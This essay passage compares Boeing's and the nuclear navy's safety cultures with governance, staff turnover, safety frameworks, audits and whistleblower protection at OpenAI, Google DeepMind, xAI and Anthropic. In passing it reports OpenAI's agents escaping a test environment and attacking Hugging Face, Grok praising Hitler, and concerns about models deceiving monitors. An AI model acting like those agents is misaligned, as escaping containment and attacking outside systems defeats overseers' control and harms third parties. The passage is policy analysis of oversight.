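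The FAA probably had more leverage than anyone inside the company. In January 2024 it limited Boeing to 38 MAXs a month, whereas before 2018 Boeing built 737s at a rate of about 52 a month. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. A large company can absorb a fine, but a production limit gives even owners who care only about money a reason to pay for quality, because they can't sell more aircraft until the regulator is satisfied. The limit had little direct effect for much of 2024, when Boeing built far fewer than 38 a month, partly because of a seven-week machinists' strike. It will also have less influence each time the FAA raises it, at the same time as the pressure to build faster returns.

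The FAA was more cautious about returning authority to Boeing. It had taken over issuing the final airworthiness certificates for new MAXs in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. From late September 2025 it let Boeing issue them in alternate weeks. Earlier that month it had proposed fines of $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had allegedly pressed a colleague with certification duties to approve a MAX after the colleague found that it did not comply. The alleged violations took place between September 2023 and February 2024, after Boeing had reorganised its certification unit and appointed the ombudsperson.

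Although the alternating weeks weren't designed for this purpose, they let the FAA compare the faults its own inspectors find with those Boeing's employees find, provided that an aircraft's condition doesn't affect whose week it falls in. A large gap between the two would be a reason to take the power back from Boeing.

### The engineers' contract and the job cuts

Boeing's engineers expressed their own view in 2026, though mainly about pay. Their union, the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA), represents about 17,000 people. On 21 August they rejected the company's contract offer, and more than 88 per cent backed authorising a strike. Boeing responded with a soft hiring freeze and advertised for temporary engineers (Johnsson, 2026, *Boeing tightens its belt as crucial SPEEA contract vote looms*). Ortberg told investors that a strike would shut down certification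 work on the 777.

The improved offer raised average pay by 36.3 per cent over four years, up from 29.4 per cent, by the union's estimate. *Engineers reach new agreement with Boeing* (McIntosh, 2026) reports that it also tightened the limits on compulsory overtime for engineers and promised a new way of telling staff about future workforce needs. Members approved it on 1 October. The engineers and scientists voted 7,895 to 3,780 in favour, according to KIRO 7's *SPEEA members approve Boeing contracts with 10% raises after rejecting earlier offer* (2026). Less overtime may mean fewer tired engineers, but none of these terms gives them more say in technical decisions, and as in 2000 they used their bargaining power mostly for other things.

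Less than six weeks later, on 9 November, Boeing's commercial division announced that it would cut 5 per cent of its workforce because output would rise more gradually. A careful manufacturer might well choose slower growth, but the cuts are risky because of who might leave. The expert panel had warned that layoff rankings could be used to punish people, and the NTSB had criticised Boeing for losing experienced workers without assessing the consequences. *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, spoke at a conference the day after the announcement. He warned against relying on dashboards alone, because the factory floor is usually "where the hard information surfaces first", and stressed that people who raise concerns must feel protected.

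Ruhmann's first point agrees with employees' statements to the panel that they preferred to talk to a manager. The job cuts will test his second point. Boeing could compare the rate of job losses among employees who had filed a safety report with the rate among similar colleagues who had not. It could also publish how much experience each team lost and whether anyone assessed the risk beforehand.

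### What would count as evidence of repair

After the door-plug accident, Boeing and the FAA agreed on six measures of production health: employee proficiency, rework caused by supplier faults, parts shortages, total rework, jobs left unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory, and faults found around delivery. These are sensible, but none directly measures whether people speak up or what happens to them when they do. The NTSB asked the FAA to convene another independent panel on Boeing's safety culture. That panel would be most useful if it repeated the first panel's questions.

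| Measure | What would suggest repair | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports | Staff report more faults before inspectors find them, and learn what became of each report | A rise could simply mean more faults |
| Retaliation | People who reported a hazard keep their jobs and get promoted as often as their colleagues | Few complaints could mean that people are afraid to complain |
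| Work finished out of sequence | Fewer unfinished jobs follow an aircraft down the line, even as output rises | Managers could approve more exceptions to the rule against moving it |

The last row may be the most informative, because each case involves a choice between keeping to the schedule and doing the work in order. Boeing would need to publish the exceptions as well. Otherwise they could pile up unseen, as NASA's waivers did.

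Deliveries and the share price are poor measures of culture. Deliveries rise when the FAA relaxes its production limit or parts arrive on time, and investors respond to the same events. Boeing delivered a record 806 airliners in 2018, the year of the first MAX crash, and its shares closed at a record high on 1 March 2019, nine days before the second.

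## How frontier AI developers have handled successions and mergers so far

Boeing was about 80 years old when it merged with McDonnell Douglas. The frontier AI developers are far younger, and founders still run most of them, so they have had few true successions, though they have had several mergers, changes of ownership and mass departures. Most had made written safety promises before these events that outsiders can check.

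### DeepMind inside Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014. They reportedly secured an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology as conditions of the sale. Google never said who sat on the board.

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure, so that a single company would not control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind had lost about £477 million in 2019 alone, and a parent company that covers such losses has little reason to give up control. DeepMind had already lost one form of independent oversight in 2018, when Google took over its health team and the team's panel of independent reviewers closed. DeepMind said the panel suited a British unit but not a global one.

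For nine years after buying DeepMind, Google mostly left it separate. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research group in California. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would speed up progress. Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, took charge of the combined laboratory and so ended up managing many of Google's researchers.

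The merger that formed Google DeepMind benefited its safety staff, at least in headcount. The long-term safety team said in August 2024 that it had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent so far in 2024. Google DeepMind also published its first framework for dangerous capabilities in May 2024.

The founders' conditions held up less well. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. A few weeks later Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it published a safety report on the model about three weeks after the release. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international commitment it had made in 2024. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

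The merger is hard to blame for that release, because competition from OpenAI would have hurried Google anyway. The weapons pledge is a clearer case. Hassabis was still in charge, so either he had changed his mind or he no longer had the power to insist on it.

### OpenAI's board, owners and safety teams

OpenAI came closest to a forced succession. On 17 November 2023 its non-profit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. A law firm that later reviewed the events found that trust had broken down and concluded that the old board had not fired him over product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired him, said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

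The episode suggests that formal authority alone is not enough to preserve a culture. OpenAI's board had an undisputed legal right to remove Altman, but it could not run the company without staff who wanted him back, many of whom also had a financial stake in its success.

The first large loss of safety staff followed in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, left and OpenAI dissolved the team (Fortune, 2024). In July 2023 OpenAI had promised the new team a fifth of the company's computing power to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. According to people familiar with the team, it never got that much. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Silicon UK, *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*). Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

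Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working there on the safety of human-level AI remained by August. This is one former employee's count of a loosely defined group. NASA's Goddard centre lost about the same share of its safety staff in 2025.

More reorganisations came later, according to Business Insider, Gizmodo and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

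| Team | What OpenAI did | What became of its head |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Folded it into other research, May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike resigned |
| AGI Readiness | Disbanded it and spread its members around the company, October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigned, wanting more freedom to publish |
| Mission Alignment | Disbanded it, February 2026 | Joshua Achiam became chief futurist, then resigned in July |
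| Safety systems | Put it under a new vice-president of research and safety, July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke left after two years in the post |
| Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks | Split its work among existing teams, July 2026 | OpenAI says the leads report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety |

The last row is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, weeks after OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that it had not disbanded the team. Both sides agree that senior people in separate teams now handle biological, cyber and other risks, and nobody seems to have lost a job.

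OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, explained the July changes in a staff memo that WIRED obtained. He wrote that demands on safety were rising because the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner. Putting safety staff beside researchers may well help them find problems earlier. Naval Reactors also combines safety and research, but its director has no product to release and stays for eight years, while OpenAI's safety teams have had a new structure or a new head almost every year.

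Almost nobody has led safety work at OpenAI for long. This turnover doesn't show that fewer people there work on safety, because the company usually moved them instead of dismissing them. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, who had been head of ethics for less than a year, also left that summer.

OpenAI also changed its ownership structure. It began in 2015 as a non-profit and in 2019 added a commercial arm with a cap on investors' returns. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation without the cap. The non-profit kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. OpenAI said this left the non-profit in control and gave it far more to spend. The attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted the plan on conditions, including that OpenAI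 keep a committee that can stop a release on safety grounds. Critics, including former employees, had argued that a company that owed investors uncapped returns would eventually put them first.

In April 2025 OpenAI weakened a written commitment, its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed.

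### Two disputes in October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Achiam, who had already left, replied that OpenAI needed to say what kind of information could justify the firings.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and maintain that they followed the working norms of the time. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator, during the Hugging Face investigation, when OpenAI was still writing its rules for such work. The three report that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

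A company can have good reasons to protect secrets and still frighten people who report hazards. It would help to know whether employees outside safety who committed similar lapses kept their jobs. The three worried in their letter that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with outside assessors. So far it has not, and in November it began a pilot with four such groups, including METR, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

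David Robinson, who had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major releases, resigned days after the firings. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's culture was broken because it relied on trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were getting bigger. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants.

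These critics describe the decline differently. Leike thought safety had been losing ground for years before 2024. Korbak and colleagues remember people being able to disagree openly until the week they themselves were fired, and they mention that 394 employees signed a petition on pacing frontier AI development. Robinson objects to the method itself, which OpenAI has used for most of its history, so if he is right, the company had no sound culture to lose.

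### xAI, X and SpaceX

Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in 2023 with 11 others. It merged with his social network X in March 2025 and with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. By mid-February, at least six of the 11 had left. xAI became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

xAI missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a final safety policy and published one that August. In between, its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts, for which the company apologised. In January 2026 regulators in several countries began investigating Grok's image tool, which users had employed to make sexualised pictures of real people. xAI then restricted it.

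The most specific accusation about how xAI treated dissent comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who left in September 2025 and sued in June 2026, days before SpaceX was due to list its shares. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his claim that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. These included the risk that Grok would spread information about weapons of mass destruction, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), which adds that neither company had commented. No court has tested the claim. Kim left five months before the SpaceX merger, so the merger cannot have caused his departure.

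It is not known whether the discipline that made SpaceX's Falcon 9 so reliable has reached its AI group. In November 2026 the group laid off about 60 people, most of the team behind its image and video tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Those people presumably knew the most about why the tool had misbehaved.

### Anthropic before and after its listing

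Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Daniela Amodei, its vice-president of safety and policy, left with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021, according to Contrary Research. If experienced staff carry a culture, their departure should have weakened OpenAI's safety work and given Anthropic a head start. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders were still involved when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, which is unusual among frontier AI developers.

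Anthropic changed its main written commitment while its founders were in charge. In 2023 it had promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready, but it removed that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors raced ahead. Critics had expected this, because a promise to stop is hardest to keep when rivals are close. The same month Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards, resigned and wrote about how hard he had found it, at Anthropic and elsewhere, to let values govern actions.

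The listing brought in new owners but gave them limited power. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the co-founders 50.1 per cent of the general votes and lets an independent trust choose most of the board. The company presents this as a way to balance profit against the public benefit. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the original filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would take over only after enough founders had left. Anthropic therefore has a written succession plan, but it will not be tested for some time.

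Pressure may come more from commitments to suppliers than from shareholders. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing power, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion a quarter. A company with commitments that large needs to keep selling better models, regardless of who holds voting control.

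### How new the staff are

AI developers have grown faster than any aerospace company has had to in peacetime. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees and OpenAI from 375 to 770 within one year, apparently 2023. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The Financial Times put OpenAI at about 4,500 in March 2026.

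The tenure formula from the discussion of experienced staff converts these counts into a share of newcomers, assuming steady growth and random departures. The departure rates come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which estimated in 2025 that 80 per cent of Anthropic's hires and 67 per cent of OpenAI's were still there after two years. That works out at about 11 per cent leaving each year at Anthropic and 20 per cent at OpenAI.

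| Company | Headcount | Growth rate g, per year | Leaving rate q, per year | Staff with under two years' service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to September 2026 | 940 to 5,300 in 21 months | 0.99 | 0.11 | 89% |
| OpenAI, to March 2026 | 770 to 4,500 in about 28 months | 0.76 | 0.20 | 85% |
| A company of constant size | No change | 0 | 0.10 | 18% |

The Anthropic figure does not depend much on the assumptions. Even if nobody had left since 2024, 82 per cent of its employees would have worked there for less than 21 months. At OpenAI, Robinson called himself one of the longest-serving employees after three and a half years, which is plausible because the company had only about 375 people shortly before he joined.

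In the simple model of hiring and socialisation, companies growing this fast keep a high standard only if recruits already hold it. Some of the safety researchers evidently do. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Korbak moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Wang came from the British government's AI safety institute, and Balesni came from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. These researchers seem to belong to a profession that spans several employers, and its habits could outlast a bad succession at any one of them. The thousands of engineers and salespeople hired in the same years don't have that kind of shared training.

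### What differs from aerospace

Most of these companies still have a founder in charge, so there is no evidence yet from them about what happens after one leaves. When a company weakened its commitments, the people responsible were usually those who had made them or colleagues who had been there at the time. This is some evidence against the view that leaders preserve a culture, although its defenders could say that these leaders had changed what they reward.

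AI development also has no settled engineering standards. A SUBSAFE auditor can check a weld against a rule that the shipyard did not write, but AI developers write their own frameworks and can revise them before a difficult release. A release that would have violated the old framework may then comply with the new one. The standards are immature partly because the science is immature. Korbak and colleagues write that the industry does not yet know how to develop models safely if it cannot monitor them, and that monitoring is getting harder.

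AI products change within weeks or months, whereas an airliner stays in service for decades. Short cycles show engineers their mistakes quickly, and a company can withdraw a faulty model in an afternoon. But they also leave less time for review and for long redesigns like Starliner's. Trial and error worked for the Falcon 9 because the early failures destroyed only rockets and cargo. It suits AI only while failures stay small enough to recover from, and Robinson doubts that they will.

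Finally, people in the AI industry disagree about the hazard itself. Thiokol's managers and engineers argued over whether cold would make the O-rings fail, but they all knew what a failed booster would do. At an AI company, one engineer may fear human extinction while a colleague worries about offensive answers. They can't give the hazard attention in proportion to its seriousness, as the IAEA asks, until they roughly agree on how serious it is.

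### When AI systems write the code

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading developers. The best evidence of how this affects engineers comes from Anthropic, which sells such a system. In March 2026 the company reported that code output per engineer had grown by 200 per cent in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. It added AI reviewers, and the share of proposed changes that received substantial comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent. A person still has to approve each change. More comments are probably an improvement, but the figures don't measure how many serious faults got through before or after.

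Apprenticeship may suffer more. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, some said they now asked its model, Claude, questions they used to ask colleagues. One senior engineer was sad that juniors came by less often, and others worried about losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work. In a randomised trial, two Anthropic-affiliated researchers, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and did not finish significantly faster.

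The evidence on responsibility is mostly opinion. One engineer in the survey expected the job to become "taking accountability for the work of 1, 5, or 100 Claudes". Admiral Rickover would have approved of the accountability, but he also expected the people he held responsible to know the equipment down to the valves. The survey and the trial both involved weaker models than those of late 2026, which do more of the work unaided. At a company where nearly nine in ten employees are new, a junior engineer who asks Claude how to fix a test may get a good answer without hearing from a veteran why the team once delayed a release over it.

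## Which mechanisms could transfer to frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers can copy some of the nuclear navy's rules, though not its decades of shared experience. Several have begun to do so by publishing safety policies, creating bodies that can stop a release, and giving outside evaluators desks in their offices. Most of these arrangements resemble a safeguard from an older industry but lack something that made the original work, often a person who can refuse a request without losing their job.

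### Power to stop a release

In the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, an engineer's objection stops the work, whereas a NASA manager can proceed while the dispute goes up the chain of command.

OpenAI has the nearest counterpart, a safety and security committee that two attorneys general required it to keep. The committee is part of the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which can remove the company's directors at any time. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model has met the company's own thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is not on the company's board but can attend its meetings. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider OpenAI's mission and not investors' returns.

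Formally, this is more power than NASA's technical authorities have. But when this arrangement took effect in October 2025, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the other committee members would have to halt a release by a company they helped run. They are also part-time directors who depend on the company's staff for evidence. Under the safety framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal group advises on each release and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides, so the engineers who know a model best can only advise.

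*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists safety reviewers' lack of a veto as a hazard in AI development. It argues that permission to raise a concern is not enough, and that an organisation must agree beforehand to treat the concern as decisive rather than reargue the point each time. The argument is based more on accidents in other industries than on observation of AI companies, but it fits Thiokol's teleconference before the Challenger launch very well.

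*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that by late September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. But their executives may have chosen to do so, and we can tell that a technical authority works only when it stops something the executives wanted.

### A safety head who is hard to dismiss

The director of Naval Reactors serves for eight years, and two cabinet secretaries must agree to shorten the term. No AI company has a head of safety with comparable protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

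Anthropic calls this executive the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in 2024 it gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. A co-founder who shares control of the company can be unpopular and still keep the job. But that security is personal, as Admiral Rickover's support in Congress was, and a hired successor would not inherit it. The post exists because of a company policy, which the board can change.

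A legislature could supply the missing protection with a fairly modest law requiring each large developer to appoint a safety head for a fixed term and to give a regulator its reasons before dismissing that person early. Eight years is probably too long, because the necessary expertise changes so fast and a long term would also protect a poor appointee. A four-year term would still cover several generations of models and, at OpenAI, would have outlasted most of the reorganisations of its safety teams.

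### Selection and apprenticeship

Rickover interviewed every recruit, then kept the good ones long enough for them to train others. AI developers can copy his interviews more easily than they can keep people that long. Safety researchers already bring their training with them when they change employers, but most other staff are new, so they have few veterans to learn from.

Deliberate practice might make up for some of the years of experience that AI companies lack. Kroll and colleagues cite studies in which team training improved safety when it helped people overcome rank and rigidly assigned roles. An AI company could rehearse a disputed launch in which a junior engineer has to stop the launch and a senior manager argues against stopping it. It could also teach from its own accidents, as SUBSAFE does with the recording of a collapsing hull. OpenAI has unusually good teaching material in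 the records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

Appointing an official critic is less promising. In experiments cited by Kroll and colleagues, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that an assigned devil's advocate has little effect when the others know the dissent is an exercise. Companies would do better to hire people who actually doubt their plans, but these people are harder to manage and may be the first to leave.

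### Safety frameworks and narrow certification

SUBSAFE certifies a narrow claim about keeping the sea out, which inspectors can check weld by weld.

The nearest counterpart is the safety framework, a company's written policy on catastrophic risks. It typically names dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build biological weapons, and describes the safeguards the company will need once a model has those capabilities. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

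Stelling and colleagues scored each of the 12 companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The gap was widest in governance, which includes decision-making, audit, board oversight and risk culture. The median there was 20 per cent, but the best practices together would have earned 75 per cent. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The gap suggests that companies could improve their governance quickly, because other industries have already worked out how.

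These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careless company with a well-drafted policy could score higher than a careful one with a vague policy. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic before it weakened its policy in February 2026.

Companies amend their own frameworks. In the version Anthropic used in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the company's independent trust. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish any material change and their reasons for it within 30 days. Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must send each new version of their framework and a log of changes to the EU's AI Office within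 five business days. Neither the law nor the code requires a regulator to approve changes first. Outsiders can at least see when a standard has become weaker, which they often could not do with NASA's waivers.

SB 53 also lets California's attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework, an amount Anthropic recently took in about every eight minutes. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and many frameworks qualify their commitments with phrases such as "as appropriate", which makes them hard to break.

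Some developers also borrow the "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI researchers have taken the name but left out much of the practice. An aircraft engine's safety case records the design decisions that made it safe, from initial design to disposal. Developers mostly write AI safety cases after a model is finished, to argue that tests have found nothing seriously wrong. A badly done safety case becomes what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

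A narrower certificate might avoid this. An auditor could certify, for example, that the company records every action its AI agents take on internal computers and that a working monitor reads them. Such a certificate would not cover most of what people fear from AI, just as SUBSAFE does not cover fire, but an inspector could check compliance on any day.

### Auditors, and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

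*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets out the fullest proposal for recurring audits. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to run OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. Under the proposal, auditors would examine a whole company, including how it uses unreleased models and makes safety decisions, instead of testing one product at a time.

It defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they get more confidential information and a view of the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

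Several details address weaknesses that ruined safeguards elsewhere:

- Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would expire when they change.
- Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, and return after a major release or a serious incident.
- People moving between an auditor and a developer, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new job.
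- A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by government, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has come closest to such an audit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR then studied Anthropic in more depth to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

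Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR made its estimate. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no money, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR employees had company equipment and desks.

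METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models, and that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

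Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to withhold anything that could help rival developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

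Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues list this allocation among the things auditors should see. The allocation is also a good test of priorities, since OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received the share it was promised. One METR employee had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it during or before the work. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's contribution. It also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions, a risk that a Navy auditor doesn't face.

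METR has nevertheless been willing to disagree with Anthropic. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this more on the models it expected to build than on those it had. The timing suggests that outside review may have had some influence, but Anthropic could have been about to say so anyway.

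The terms of these reviews have changed as reviewers have gained more access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review from October, relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, because a review based on limited access gives the company little to redact.

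### A customer or regulator who can judge the answer

The Air Force's launch record improved when it paid for its own specialists at the Aerospace Corporation and refused to launch until those specialists were satisfied. Most of an AI developer's customers can tell whether a model is useful to them but not whether it would deceive a monitor. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, especially for defence and health, which would make at least one large customer better informed.

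Among regulators, the EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in Europe and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It still needs enough engineers to know what to ask for. Britain's AI Security Institute has such engineers and works with Anthropic on the company's models, but it cannot stop a release.

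Without legal powers or a contract, outsiders can't make a company share information. On 27 November, the chair of a UK House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment. A week later, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company. Even a legislature that obtained the full report would need people who could interpret it, since METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what much of the evidence meant.

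### Protection for people who report hazards

The people who exposed the falsified steel tests in Tacoma and the cheating at the Navy's reactor school had no special responsibility for investigating misconduct.

SB 53 protects a narrower group: employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting to the attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed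 the person anyway.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported every month and tell directors about reports at least every quarter. This is better than Boeing's Speak Up portal as the FAA's expert panel described it, because the developer has to follow up. But a salesperson or data-centre technician who notices something wrong has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers suspected breaches of law and may not cover a report about an unwise but legal experiment.

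The EU code is broader and softer. Signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture, and the code gives examples: leaders who communicate the framework clearly, staff who can challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, reporting channels that people use, annual reminders about whistleblower protection, and no retaliation. Another example is anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns. The Snorre A platform did well in such a survey a year before its blowout, so the AI Office should give more weight to what happened to people who used the reporting channels than to survey results.

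Kroll and colleagues would expect none of these mechanisms to achieve much alone. They agree with Silbey that managers can't simply install a culture. In their view, a culture can make it acceptable for a junior person to object, but the objection succeeds only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss. By that account, a legal channel still has some value, because it takes a report to directors and officials who may have decided to accept the loss even if a line manager has not.

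### Ownership terms that outlast the founders

Congress protected Rickover's arrangements by making them hard for anyone in the Navy to change. Anthropic has tried to do something similar through its share structure.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors but has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says the Trust has five trustees, with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust could initially choose one of five directors and was to gain the right to choose a majority in stages. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the Trust had the right to fill four of seven seats.

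*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's charter, points out that one of the board seats the Trust fills had been empty since May and that the chief executive breaks ties. With three directors chosen by the Trust and three by stockholders, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have had the deciding vote. By leaving the seat empty for months, the Trust gave up its majority and some of the power its founders designed it to have.

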